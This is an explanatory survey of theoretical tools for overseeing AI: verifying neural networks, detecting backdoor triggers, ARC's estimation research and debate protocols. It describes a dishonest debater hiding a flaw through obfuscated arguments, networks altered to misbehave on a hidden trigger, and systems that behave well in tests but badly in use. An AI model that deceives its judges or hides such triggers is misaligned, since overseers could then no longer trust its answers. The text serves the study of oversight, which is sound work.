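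Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train a network to output a reason together with each decision. During training, a first pass through the network produces a decision and a set of input features as the reason. A second pass keeps those features and changes the others, and training penalizes the network if its decision changes or the reason is long. In the version below, an automated attack looked for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the decision.

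| Images | Share of pixels in reason | Reasons that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99% | +0.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0% | 90% | −2.0 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.5% | 81% | −4.7 |

Producing a reason for a large photograph took about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with two to four and a half minutes for methods that explain an already trained network. The reasons were not always smaller. For film reviews, they contained between 29% and 50% of the words, more than those from the other methods, but they were valid more often.

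Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence than a proof. In this study, reasons from Anchors, one of the two sampling methods, survived the attack for 97.5% of handwritten digits, but the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 25% of Anchors' reasons for such digits. The two studies used different networks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that attacks miss many failures. An overseer could have a self-explaining network propose a reason and a verifier check it. This takes one proof per decision instead of one per input, but even one proof can be intractable for a large network.

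## Proving that a neural network has a safety property

A sufficient reason explains one decision, but an overseer may need to know that a network never does something dangerous. Certified circuits and provable explanations already rely on verifiers for proofs of this kind. Finding such proofs is intractable in general, even for networks simplified in several obvious ways.

### Checking infinitely many inputs

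Suppose a ReLU network controls the pressure in a boiler. Its inputs are two sensor readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and an output above 4 would be dangerous. The network adds up the outputs of three hidden units:

- Unit A outputs max(0, x − y).
- Unit B outputs max(0, y − x).
- Unit C outputs max(0, x + y + 1).

Verifying a network means determining whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Linear inequalities define both the region and the forbidden outputs. The boiler network is safe if no pair of readings gives an output above 4. Testing a million pairs cannot prove the network safe, because infinitely many pairs remain untested.

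Katz and colleagues published the original proof that this question is NP-complete in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) fixed flaws in both halves of that proof. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the question is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

As with sufficient reasons, we can show that this problem is hard by building a network with one hidden unit per clause of a 3-SAT formula. The clause "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" becomes the unit max(0, z − x − y), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Here the inputs can also be fractions between 0 and 1, so for each variable x the network adds a penalty of x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive if x is a fraction. The sum of the clause units and penalties can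 therefore be 0 if and only if the formula has a solution.

If the formula has no solution, the total is always at least 1. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, and fractional inputs that lower that clause's term raise the penalties by at least as much. Allowing a small margin of error in the output therefore does not make verification easier.

### Units that can be on or off

Once the on-off state of every unit is fixed, a ReLU network is linear, and solving a linear program shows in polynomial time whether the network can produce a forbidden output. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), arguments throughout the verification literature use this fact by guessing which units are active and then solving a linear program.

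Many units don't require a guess because they are on for every allowed input or off for every allowed input. In the boiler network, x + y + 1 is always between 1 and 3, so unit C is always on. Units A and B are undecided, since each is on for some readings and off for others. With u undecided units, there are at most 2^u patterns to check, which is four here instead of eight. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of undecided units. With 20 undecided units, a computer may have to solve about a million linear programs, and with 60, about 10^18.

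Verification tools try to avoid checking every pattern. Many use branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state-of-the-art approach. The tool first calculates a rough upper limit on the output. In the boiler network, units A and B are each at most 1 and unit C is at most 3, so the output is at most 5. This limit is too high to prove safety, but the network may still be safe, because the units may never reach their highest values together.

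The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, unit B is off and the output is (x − y) + (x + y + 1) = 2x + 1, which is at most 3. If y is larger, the output is 2y + 1, which is also at most 3. The network is therefore safe, and one split settled both undecided units. A split can also settle several units at once in larger networks, but this isn't guaranteed.

The number of undecided units depends on both the network and the region. If x is between 0.6 and 0.7 and y is between 0.2 and 0.3, unit A is always on and unit B is always off, so a single linear program is enough. This is why verifiers can often prove that small changes to one photograph will not alter a network's answer, but have much more trouble proving a statement about all photographs.

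### Networks with few inputs

A small number of inputs also limits the number of patterns. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. In general, n units and d inputs give at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For 100 units, this is 166,751 regions with three inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. The number of conceivable patterns is about 10^30 in both cases.

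A network with one hidden layer is linear within each region, so solving one linear program per region is enough to check whether the property holds. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm of this kind whose running time is polynomial in the number of units when everything else is fixed. Each further hidden layer divides every region into smaller ones. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that verifying a network with h hidden layers of at most n units each takes n^(hd) time, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input.

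This is practical for a controller with three sensors and one hidden layer, but the running time has the number of inputs, d, in the exponent. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs even with one hidden layer, so d very likely has to stay in the exponent. They reduce from a version of Clique in which the agents belong to k teams and the task is to choose one agent from each team so that all the chosen agents exchange messages with one another.

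The network in this reduction has one input per team, and each agent has a number, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 or 21. Setting a team's input to an agent's number selects that agent. For each team, a group of units adds 1 to the output if the input is the number of one of the team's agents. For each pair of teams, another group adds 1 if the sum of their inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two agents who exchange messages. The numbers are chosen so that every pair has a different sum, so a sum identifies the pair. With three teams, the output can reach 6 if one agent can be chosen from each team so that all three exchange messages with one another. Otherwise, it is at most 5. The number of units grows with the number of agents and channels, but the number of inputs is only k, the number of teams.

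Networks with two hidden layers are W[2]-hard to verify, those with three are W[3]-hard, and so on. Approximating the highest output within any constant factor is also hard. Verifying a network with one hidden layer remains hard even if its weights are small and each unit has few connections, because the network in the reduction already meets both restrictions.

Froese and colleagues also claimed that checking every region is essentially optimal, because an algorithm with an exponent growing more slowly than d would contradict ETH. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 removed the support for this claim, so an algorithm with √d in the exponent, for example, may exist. The refutation does not affect the W[1]-hardness results.

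Other properties of the same networks can be easier to check. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that deciding whether a single layer always gives different inputs different outputs is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. Their algorithm searches for a region where the outputs of the active units don't determine the input. At each step it finds at most d + 1 units, at least one of which must be active, and tries each in turn. The search tree has at most (d + 1)^d nodes, or 64 when d = 3, however many units the layer has. The later paper by Froese and colleagues shows that this tractability very likely does not extend to networks with more than one hidden layer.

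### Deep and narrow networks

A network with a single input can still be intractable to verify if it is deep. One real number can encode a list of true-or-false values, and successive layers can extract them one at a time.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* to determine how narrow a network can be and still be hard to verify. They write the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, so they leave out the digits 0 and 2 to create gaps between the permitted values, where the output can change gradually from one answer to the other. Another part of the network measures how far the input is from a valid code, so that an invalid input cannot count as a solution.

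With this encoding, verification is NP-complete for networks with one input and four units per layer. With one unit per layer, it takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three units are open if the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

The result also shows that low treewidth does not make verification tractable. In a network with four units per layer, units connect only to the layers directly before and after their own, so the treewidth is at most 7. Low treewidth does make it easy to find the most probable explanation in many Bayesian networks, because each variable in them has only a few possible values, whereas a ReLU unit can output a number with thousands of digits.

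Limiting precision removes this difficulty. If each unit can output only q values, a layer of w units has at most q^w states, and a computer can work out layer by layer which of them can occur. With 16 values and four units per layer, each layer has at most 65,536 states, so even a very deep network is easy to verify.

The table shows which restrictions make the verification of ReLU networks tractable.

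| Small quantities | Result |
|---|---|
| Undecided units | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Width and depth | Fixed-parameter tractable, because the network has few units |
| Width and number of values per unit | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Inputs and depth | Polynomial time for each fixed combination, but W[1]-hard |
| Depth | NP-hard with one hidden layer |
| Inputs and width | NP-hard with one input and four units per layer |
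| Treewidth | NP-hard |

Controllers raise a further problem because they run repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a network with four units per layer can simulate any computer program if it receives its own output as its next input. Deciding whether such a network reaches a forbidden state is NP-complete if the number of repetitions is at most polynomial in the size of the input. If the number can be exponentially large, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Without any limit, it is undecidable. Guaranteeing safety for the next hundred steps is therefore a much easier problem for an overseer than guaranteeing it forever.

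### Designing networks for verification

The problems in the verification competition VNN-COMP have the same form as the boiler example. Complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN always reach the right answer given enough time, but even for the 31-neuron digit network in the experiments on certified circuits, a proof took 20 seconds on average. Hard cases can also survive random noise in a network's parameters, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), so we can't count on them being too fragile to occur in practice.

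Developers can instead build networks that are easier to verify. They can penalize undecided units, the main source of difficulty, during training. They can also limit precision, as in a binarized network, where each unit outputs one of two values and the weights are usually binary too. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested such networks on handwritten digits and on controlling an aircraft collision avoidance system. Binarized networks tend to perform slightly worse and are harder to train, but the results suggest that faster verification may justify these drawbacks.

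Goyal and Dutta (2026) show in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that it takes polynomial time to check whether covering part of an image with a patch of a single shade of gray can change the network's answer. As the shade goes from black to white, each unit in the first layer switches at most once, so a thousand units divide the range of shades into at most 1,001 intervals. Later layers receive only the states of these units, so the network's answer is the same throughout each interval, and one test per interval is enough. A deep ReLU network with one input can be intractable to verify because its units pass on exact numbers rather than one of two states.

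A third option is an input-convex network, in which all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. The output is then a convex function, shaped like a bowl, and a linear program can find its lowest point in a region however many layers the network has. Verification takes polynomial time if only low outputs are dangerous. If high outputs are dangerous and each input has its own fixed range, the highest output is at a corner of the region. With n inputs there are 2^n corners, or 1,024 for ten inputs, and checking each one makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

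Finding the highest output is still NP-hard when there are many inputs. The sum of units A and B in the boiler network is the distance between x and y. Suppose a network has one input per agent and adds up these distances for every pair of agents that exchange messages. Its highest output is then the largest number of these pairs that can be separated by dividing the agents into two groups. Finding this number is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

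### Does intractability make assurance impossible?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that as AI systems become more capable, society will tolerate fewer errors, but checking that a system meets the stricter standard will become intractable. Yao concludes that developers must limit capability, accept risks they cannot verify, or find a new approach to safety.

The main hardness proof uses a system with m yes-or-no inputs that behaves unsafely exactly when the inputs make a given formula false. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all inputs, and deciding this is coNP-complete. If the formula is ever false, the system fails on at least one of the 2^m input combinations, so the problem is just as hard when the overseer permits an error rate below 2^(−m).

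This proof does not support Yao's claim that, for any sufficiently complex system, a practical safety standard such as one error in a billion falls within the intractable range. That range shrinks as the number of inputs, m, grows. With 30 or more inputs, 2^(−m) is less than one in a billion, so the proof no longer covers this standard. With 29 or fewer, the proof applies, but a computer can test every combination of input values in at most 537 million runs. More generally, whenever the proof applies to an error rate ε, testing every combination takes fewer than 1/ε runs.

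For systems with more inputs, random testing can provide statistical evidence. If three billion random inputs produce no failure, the error rate is below one in a billion with 95% confidence, regardless of m. Running that many tests takes a lot of computation, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs from a different source.

Yao has a better argument for caring about rare failures. A capable system may seek out edge cases, or behave well in tests and badly in use, and a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to require safety on every input, but the hardness result is about the worst possible network, and a developer only has to verify the network that will be deployed. If the boiler network had a final layer that capped its output at 4, a one-line proof would show that it was safe whatever the other layers computed.

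Such a cap works only if a simple property of the output defines safety. Nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a list of linear inequalities. Yao treats the difficulty of specifying safety as a second barrier. It is a more serious obstacle than coNP-completeness to proving that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

Two of Yao's other claims are also too strong. Verification has not been proved to require exponential time, since coNP-completeness does not imply this, and the refutation of ETH has removed the usual reason to expect it. Yao also states a theorem that safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that random weights would almost surely not produce one. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. Under that assumption, if any network has a larger margin than required, all networks with nearly the same weights are safe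 too, so safe networks have positive measure.

### Recognizing hidden triggers

Someone may have altered a network to misbehave on one particular input, called its trigger. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that detecting such an alteration before the trigger appears might be impossible. A less ambitious defense is to recognize the trigger when it arrives.

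Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) asked for which classes of functions a defender can detect a backdoor trigger. In their model, an attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on at most a tiny share of all inputs. The defender receives a function that may have been altered, together with a new input, and must flag the input if it is the trigger but rarely flag ordinary inputs.

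Detecting inputs on which a function has been altered is feasible for every class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from random examples. The defender runs the function on random inputs, which almost certainly include none of the altered ones, and learns a fresh copy from the results. If the function and the copy disagree on a new input, the defender flags that input.

For decision trees, the defender does not need to learn anything. Suppose the inputs are random yes-or-no answers, the original and altered trees have at most 1,000 leaves each, and they disagree on at most one in ten billion inputs. The defender flags every input that ends in a leaf reached by at most one in 100,000 inputs. Because the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the defender flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

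It also catches at least 99% of triggers. A random trigger has at least a 99% chance of ending in a common leaf of the original tree. If such a trigger also ended in a common leaf of the altered tree, the trees would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is more than one in ten billion inputs. This contradicts the assumption, so the trigger must end in a rare leaf of the altered tree.

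Christiano and colleagues prove, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, that no efficient defense works for all polynomial-size programs. The obstacle is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that an efficient observer can learn nothing from the code beyond what the program outputs. A central open problem, according to UK AISI, is whether any natural class of functions can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned.

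### Explanations and estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for other kinds of evidence that a network is safe. Its research starts from the no-coincidence principle, the idea that any behavior that would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence has a structural reason.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Neyman published in 2025, turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the question is whether any input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so one would expect about 1,000 cases. The probability of having none by coincidence is around 10^(−445).

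According to the conjecture, every circuit without such a case has a short explanation that a computer can check in polynomial time. The checker must also reject every possible explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

The claim that no input produces a certain kind of output has the same form as a safety property. If every true claim of this kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. The conjecture requires less than a proof, because the checker may be wrong about some circuits as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. UK AISI lists proving the conjecture as an open problem. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation for a given network could be intractable.

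ARC is currently trying to estimate a network's failure rate without relying on samples of its behavior. Suppose a system causes a disaster only if 30 conditions hold at once, and each holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. Calculating this takes 29 multiplications, while a tester would need about a billion runs to expect one failure. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 50%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on what the estimator knows about how the parts of the system are related.

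ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. In one of its examples, each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose 540 out of 1,000 tested numbers score +1. Sampling would estimate the average score of all the numbers as 0.08. ARC's estimator treats each untested number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so it divides the tested numbers' total score of 80 by 2^30 and gets an average of about 0.00000007.

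According to ARC's Matching Sampling Principle, estimators of this kind can do at least as well as sampling on random instances of any architecture. ARC's estimator for multilayer perceptrons with normally distributed inputs calculates the mean, spread and higher-order statistics of each layer's outputs from those of the previous layer. On average over random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to estimate the network's mean output to a given accuracy.

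Training adds structure that random networks lack, so ARC also wants to identify this structure and give it to the estimator as advice. A developer could then estimate the probability of catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it, even if no test had produced such a failure. Because obfuscation could hide the structure in a finished network, ARC plans to monitor training and record the structure as it forms. This part of the plan is at an early stage, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

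## Judging a long computation through debate

An overseer who cannot prove that an AI system is safe on every input may still want to check one of its answers. That answer may rest on far more work than a person could repeat, such as a million steps of calculation or a review of thousands of studies. Several methods let a weak judge check such work by looking at a tiny part of it. The effort these methods require depends on the depth of the work, meaning the length of its longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. When some steps call for human judgment, the effort also depends on how easily a few mistakes could overturn the conclusion.

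### Finding the first disputed step

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have run the same program for 1,048,576 steps and report different results. The judge asks both for the contents of the program's memory after step 524,288. If their reports differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 halvings, Alice and Bob agree on the memory before one step and disagree on it after that step. The judge carries out that step and learns who is wrong.

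The judge has compared 20 pairs of reports and run one step instead of a million. Doubling the program's length adds only one more halving. The method guarantees the right result as long as Alice or Bob is honest. If both are wrong, showing that one is wrong does not make the other's result correct.

A judge can even check a single party who may be lying, if the computation is shallow. Take a computation with S basic operations, depth d and an input of length n. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, prove that a judge can check its result in time

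(n + d) · polylog(S),

where polylog(S) is a fixed power of log S. Going from a million operations to a billion raises log S only from 20 to 30, so the judge's work grows with depth and hardly with size. Adding up a million numbers has a depth of 20, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Scrambling a message a million times, with each round starting from the last result, appears to have a depth of at least a million, so the judge saves nothing.

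The judge works back from the output one layer of operations at a time. The protocol encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial, and the judge asks a series of random questions that reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about a single point on the polynomial for the layer before. The last claim is about the input, which the judge can check directly. The judge accepts a false result with a probability of at most 1/2, however much computing power the other party has, so 20 repetitions reduce the risk to about one in a million. The operations must follow a regular pattern with a short description, because the judge doesn't have time to read them all.

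When two parties compete and one of them is honest, adding rounds can reduce how much the communication grows with the computation's depth. The protocol in Kol and Raz (2014), *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, takes r rounds and exchanges d^(1/r) · polylog(S) bits for a circuit of depth d and size S. For a depth of a million, the factor d^(1/r) is a million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

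Both results require an exact mathematical description of every step. But reviewing evidence or drafting a contract includes steps that require human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about checking a single powerful party are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. Competition between two parties partly restores the ability to check such computations.

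### Debate between perfect players

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, the systems can answer questions without debating.

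Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice may object that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows a single path through it. If both sides always choose their best argument, the outcome of that path shows who is right.

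Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE through a debate with perfect play and a polynomial number of statements. Suppose Alice claims to know the exact number of primes below 2^1000. She states how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, picks that half for the next round. After 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

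The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which in this example would require Alice and Bob to count the primes in a range with far more numbers than the universe has atoms. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for real debates on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that experiments must determine when this claim holds.

With perfect players, the judge has to read very little. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to locate the operation and three to check it. The same method works on the judge's own calculations in a longer debate, so for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge reads only on the order of log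 n bits, where n is the length of the input in bits. No protocol can do much better, because a judge needs at least log n bits whenever the answer depends on the whole input.

For a million-bit input, the paper shows that the judge must read at least about 20 bits, however complex the problem is. If the judge's own calculation takes a trillion operations, the upper bound is 43 bits. This is still tiny, but the result leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

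### A flaw that neither side can find

Limited computing power can give a dishonest debater the advantage. Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime, although it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She argues that x has no divisor between 2 and its square root. She splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob knows that she is lying, because a fast test shows that x is not prime. But the test does not reveal a divisor, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

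Bob has to guess which interval to dispute. Alice splits that interval into ten again, and after about 300 rounds a single number is left. The judge checks whether it divides x. Bob wins only if he guessed correctly in every round, and the probability of that is around one in 10^300.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses primality testing to illustrate the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard subclaims. Both debaters know that one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which. In the primality example, the honest debater could ask the judge to run a fast primality test, but on other questions he may have no such alternative. The judge also cannot reject every argument of this form, because an honest argument that a number is prime could look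 exactly the same. Honesty can therefore be intractably harder than deception in some debates, so UK AISI does not expect earlier forms of debate to make AI systems honest.

### Writing out the whole argument

Alice's trick works because she never has to write out her argument in full. In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from 2023, she does:

1. Alice writes down every step, including the answer she expects from a human wherever a step calls for judgment.
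2. Bob points to a step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with the help of human judgment if necessary.

Alice can no longer use the divisor argument, because it has about 10^300 steps. If she can write an argument out, Bob can check it step by step with about as much computation as she used. For an argument of T steps, each debater does on the order of T log T work. Humans answer a constant number of questions, so checking a 1,000-page contract takes no more human judgments than checking one page.

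Human judgments vary from person to person, so the protocol needs more of them. Suppose Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She must predict what share of people would consider the study clearly flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction.

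The sample size depends on a number K. If changing the probability of every human answer by one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the protocol needs on the order of K^2 answers. K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T. The constants are also large, so even with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to a single disputed question.

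A more basic limitation is that a person must in principle be able to check the whole argument. An AI system that writes software would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible objection. In ordinary debate, it would only have to explain the parts its opponent challenged.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice can again leave most of the argument unwritten. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be:

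1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Alice gains if these new estimates imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
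4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At the lowest level, the judge compares Bob's probability with a human judgment.

Bob can respond to the divisor argument by saying that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a divisor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. This is consistent with his view that x is not prime. Suppose Alice picks an interval and says that 10% is too high, and suppose the judge could look up the truth. She would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. To do better than that, she would have to know more than Bob does about where the divisor is.

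Bob needs more computation than Alice. The theorem measures it by how often he has to run a system like hers. If Alice is to answer all but a share 5ε of questions correctly, the bound is on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d^2 · ρ^(2d+2) / ε^2,

where n is the length of the input and ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims.

| Quantity | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Depth d | Each extra level multiplies it by about ρ^2 |
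| Subclaims per claim, q | The factor q · 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten |
| Sensitivity ρ | With five levels, doubling ρ multiplies it by 4,096 |
| Allowed error ε | Halving the error multiplies it by four |

When these four quantities are fixed, the bound grows only in proportion to n. But they cannot be chosen independently if the protocol is to save work. The full argument has q^d claims at its lowest level, so for deep arguments the protocol saves work only if q is greater than ρ^2. If ρ = 4, each claim needs at least 17 subclaims, which makes the factor q · 2^(3q) alone at least about 4 × 10^16.

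The bound also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. In practice, training would have to find a good strategy without those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several steps for each step of Alice's training, because the guarantee assumes that he responds well to whatever she currently does. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them.

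### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can also use this strategy to defeat an honest Alice. Even if x is prime, he can claim that one of the ten intervals contains a divisor. He is completely wrong about x but only ten percentage points wrong about each interval, one point wrong about each smaller interval, and so on, until the error is too small to matter. The judge cannot distinguish this case from the one in which Alice lies, so the protocol rejects both arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable.

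An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cannot add up to a large error about its conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper uses a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors are arranged. This condition replaces the first version's (ε, ρ)-stability, where ε is the size of the errors in the subclaims' probabilities and ρ controls their effect on the conclusion, because that definition led to an error in the main theorem.

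The table applies the current definition to arguments with 99 subclaims.

| Argument | Mistakes that can overturn it | ρ | Largest effect of a 1% error in each subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, with 66 in favor | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Most studies support a drug, with 50 in favor | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| A proof in which all 99 steps must be right | 1 | 99 | 99% |

Unlike the mathematical proof, the review with 66 favorable studies is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

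### Random checks instead of estimates

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that handles the same class of problems without Bob's computationally intensive estimates. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob uses a linear program to calculate the sensitivity ρ of her argument. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same linear program, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the lowest level, a human judges whether Alice's answer is right.

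Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug. If most of the studies don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 must be misreported, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. In general, the probability of finding a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level and at least ρ^(−d) over a debate with d levels.

Suppose each study's verdict rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and so on for five levels. The full argument then has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. One debate has at least a 1 in 880 chance of exposing a lie, so about 2,600 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to expose it with 95% probability. If Alice had instead claimed 50 favorable studies out of 99 at every level, reaching 95% would take almost a billion debates.

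An honest Alice who can answer her subclaims and stay within the limit wins whatever Bob does. A dishonest Alice risks exposure on every question, not just on average, and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on hers. This should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and not see how people reach them. Their proof assumes that all the claims at the lowest level are different. To be right with 90% probability, a judge needs at least 0.8 · ρ^d human judgments, or about 700 for the five-level review, even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. So an argument that rests on human judgment must be stable as well as shallow for a judge to check it with few human judgments.

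Bob only solves a linear program and draws random numbers in this protocol, which an ordinary program could do, so he doesn't need to understand the subject. The linear program can have up to 2^q conditions if the subclaims are combined in a complicated way, but for a majority vote the solution is a simple formula. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their lower bound suggests that this alone won't help as long as human judgment remains a black box.

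*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that we can't take for granted what debate needs, which is two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Its method uses only one system, but requires that the conclusion stay the same if a small share of the human answers is wrong. The system commits to its list of answers in advance, so that it cannot adapt them to the judge's questions, and the judge then checks a random sample. If errors in 1% of the answers can never change the conclusion, on the order of 100 checks are enough, however many answers the computation uses. This assumes that the system cannot break certain kinds of cryptography. Without that assumption, the number of checks also grows with the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

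This restriction is closely related to stability, but it treats all human answers alike. In the five-level review, errors in one of every 6,700 answers can overturn the conclusion, so uniform sampling would need several times as many checks as following Alice's claims down the tree. The method also requires an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas a debater can choose how to break up each claim during the debate.

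Some restriction is unavoidable with a single party too. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If a conclusion depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the judge has to check them all.

### Is stability the right restriction?

UK AISI lists this as an open question and asks whether a better definition exists. The lower bound by Li and colleagues partly answers it. For protocols that break up claims step by step and treat human judgment as a black box, sensitivity determines how much work checking takes, up to a modest factor. A weaker condition would be enough only if a protocol could use more information about how people judge.

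UK AISI also asks which natural assumptions would let a polynomial-time algorithm construct Bob's estimates. It suspects that exponential time is necessary in general. The protocol by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because Bob makes no estimates, but the original question remains open.

Another difficulty is that most real arguments are unstable in at least one place. For example, before reviewing the studies on a drug, Alice has to decide what "effective" means, and if she gets this wrong, the rest of her argument can fail. UK AISI suspects that such accidental mistakes do less harm than deliberate ones, and would like a theory that requires less stability when debaters only have to avoid deliberate mistakes.

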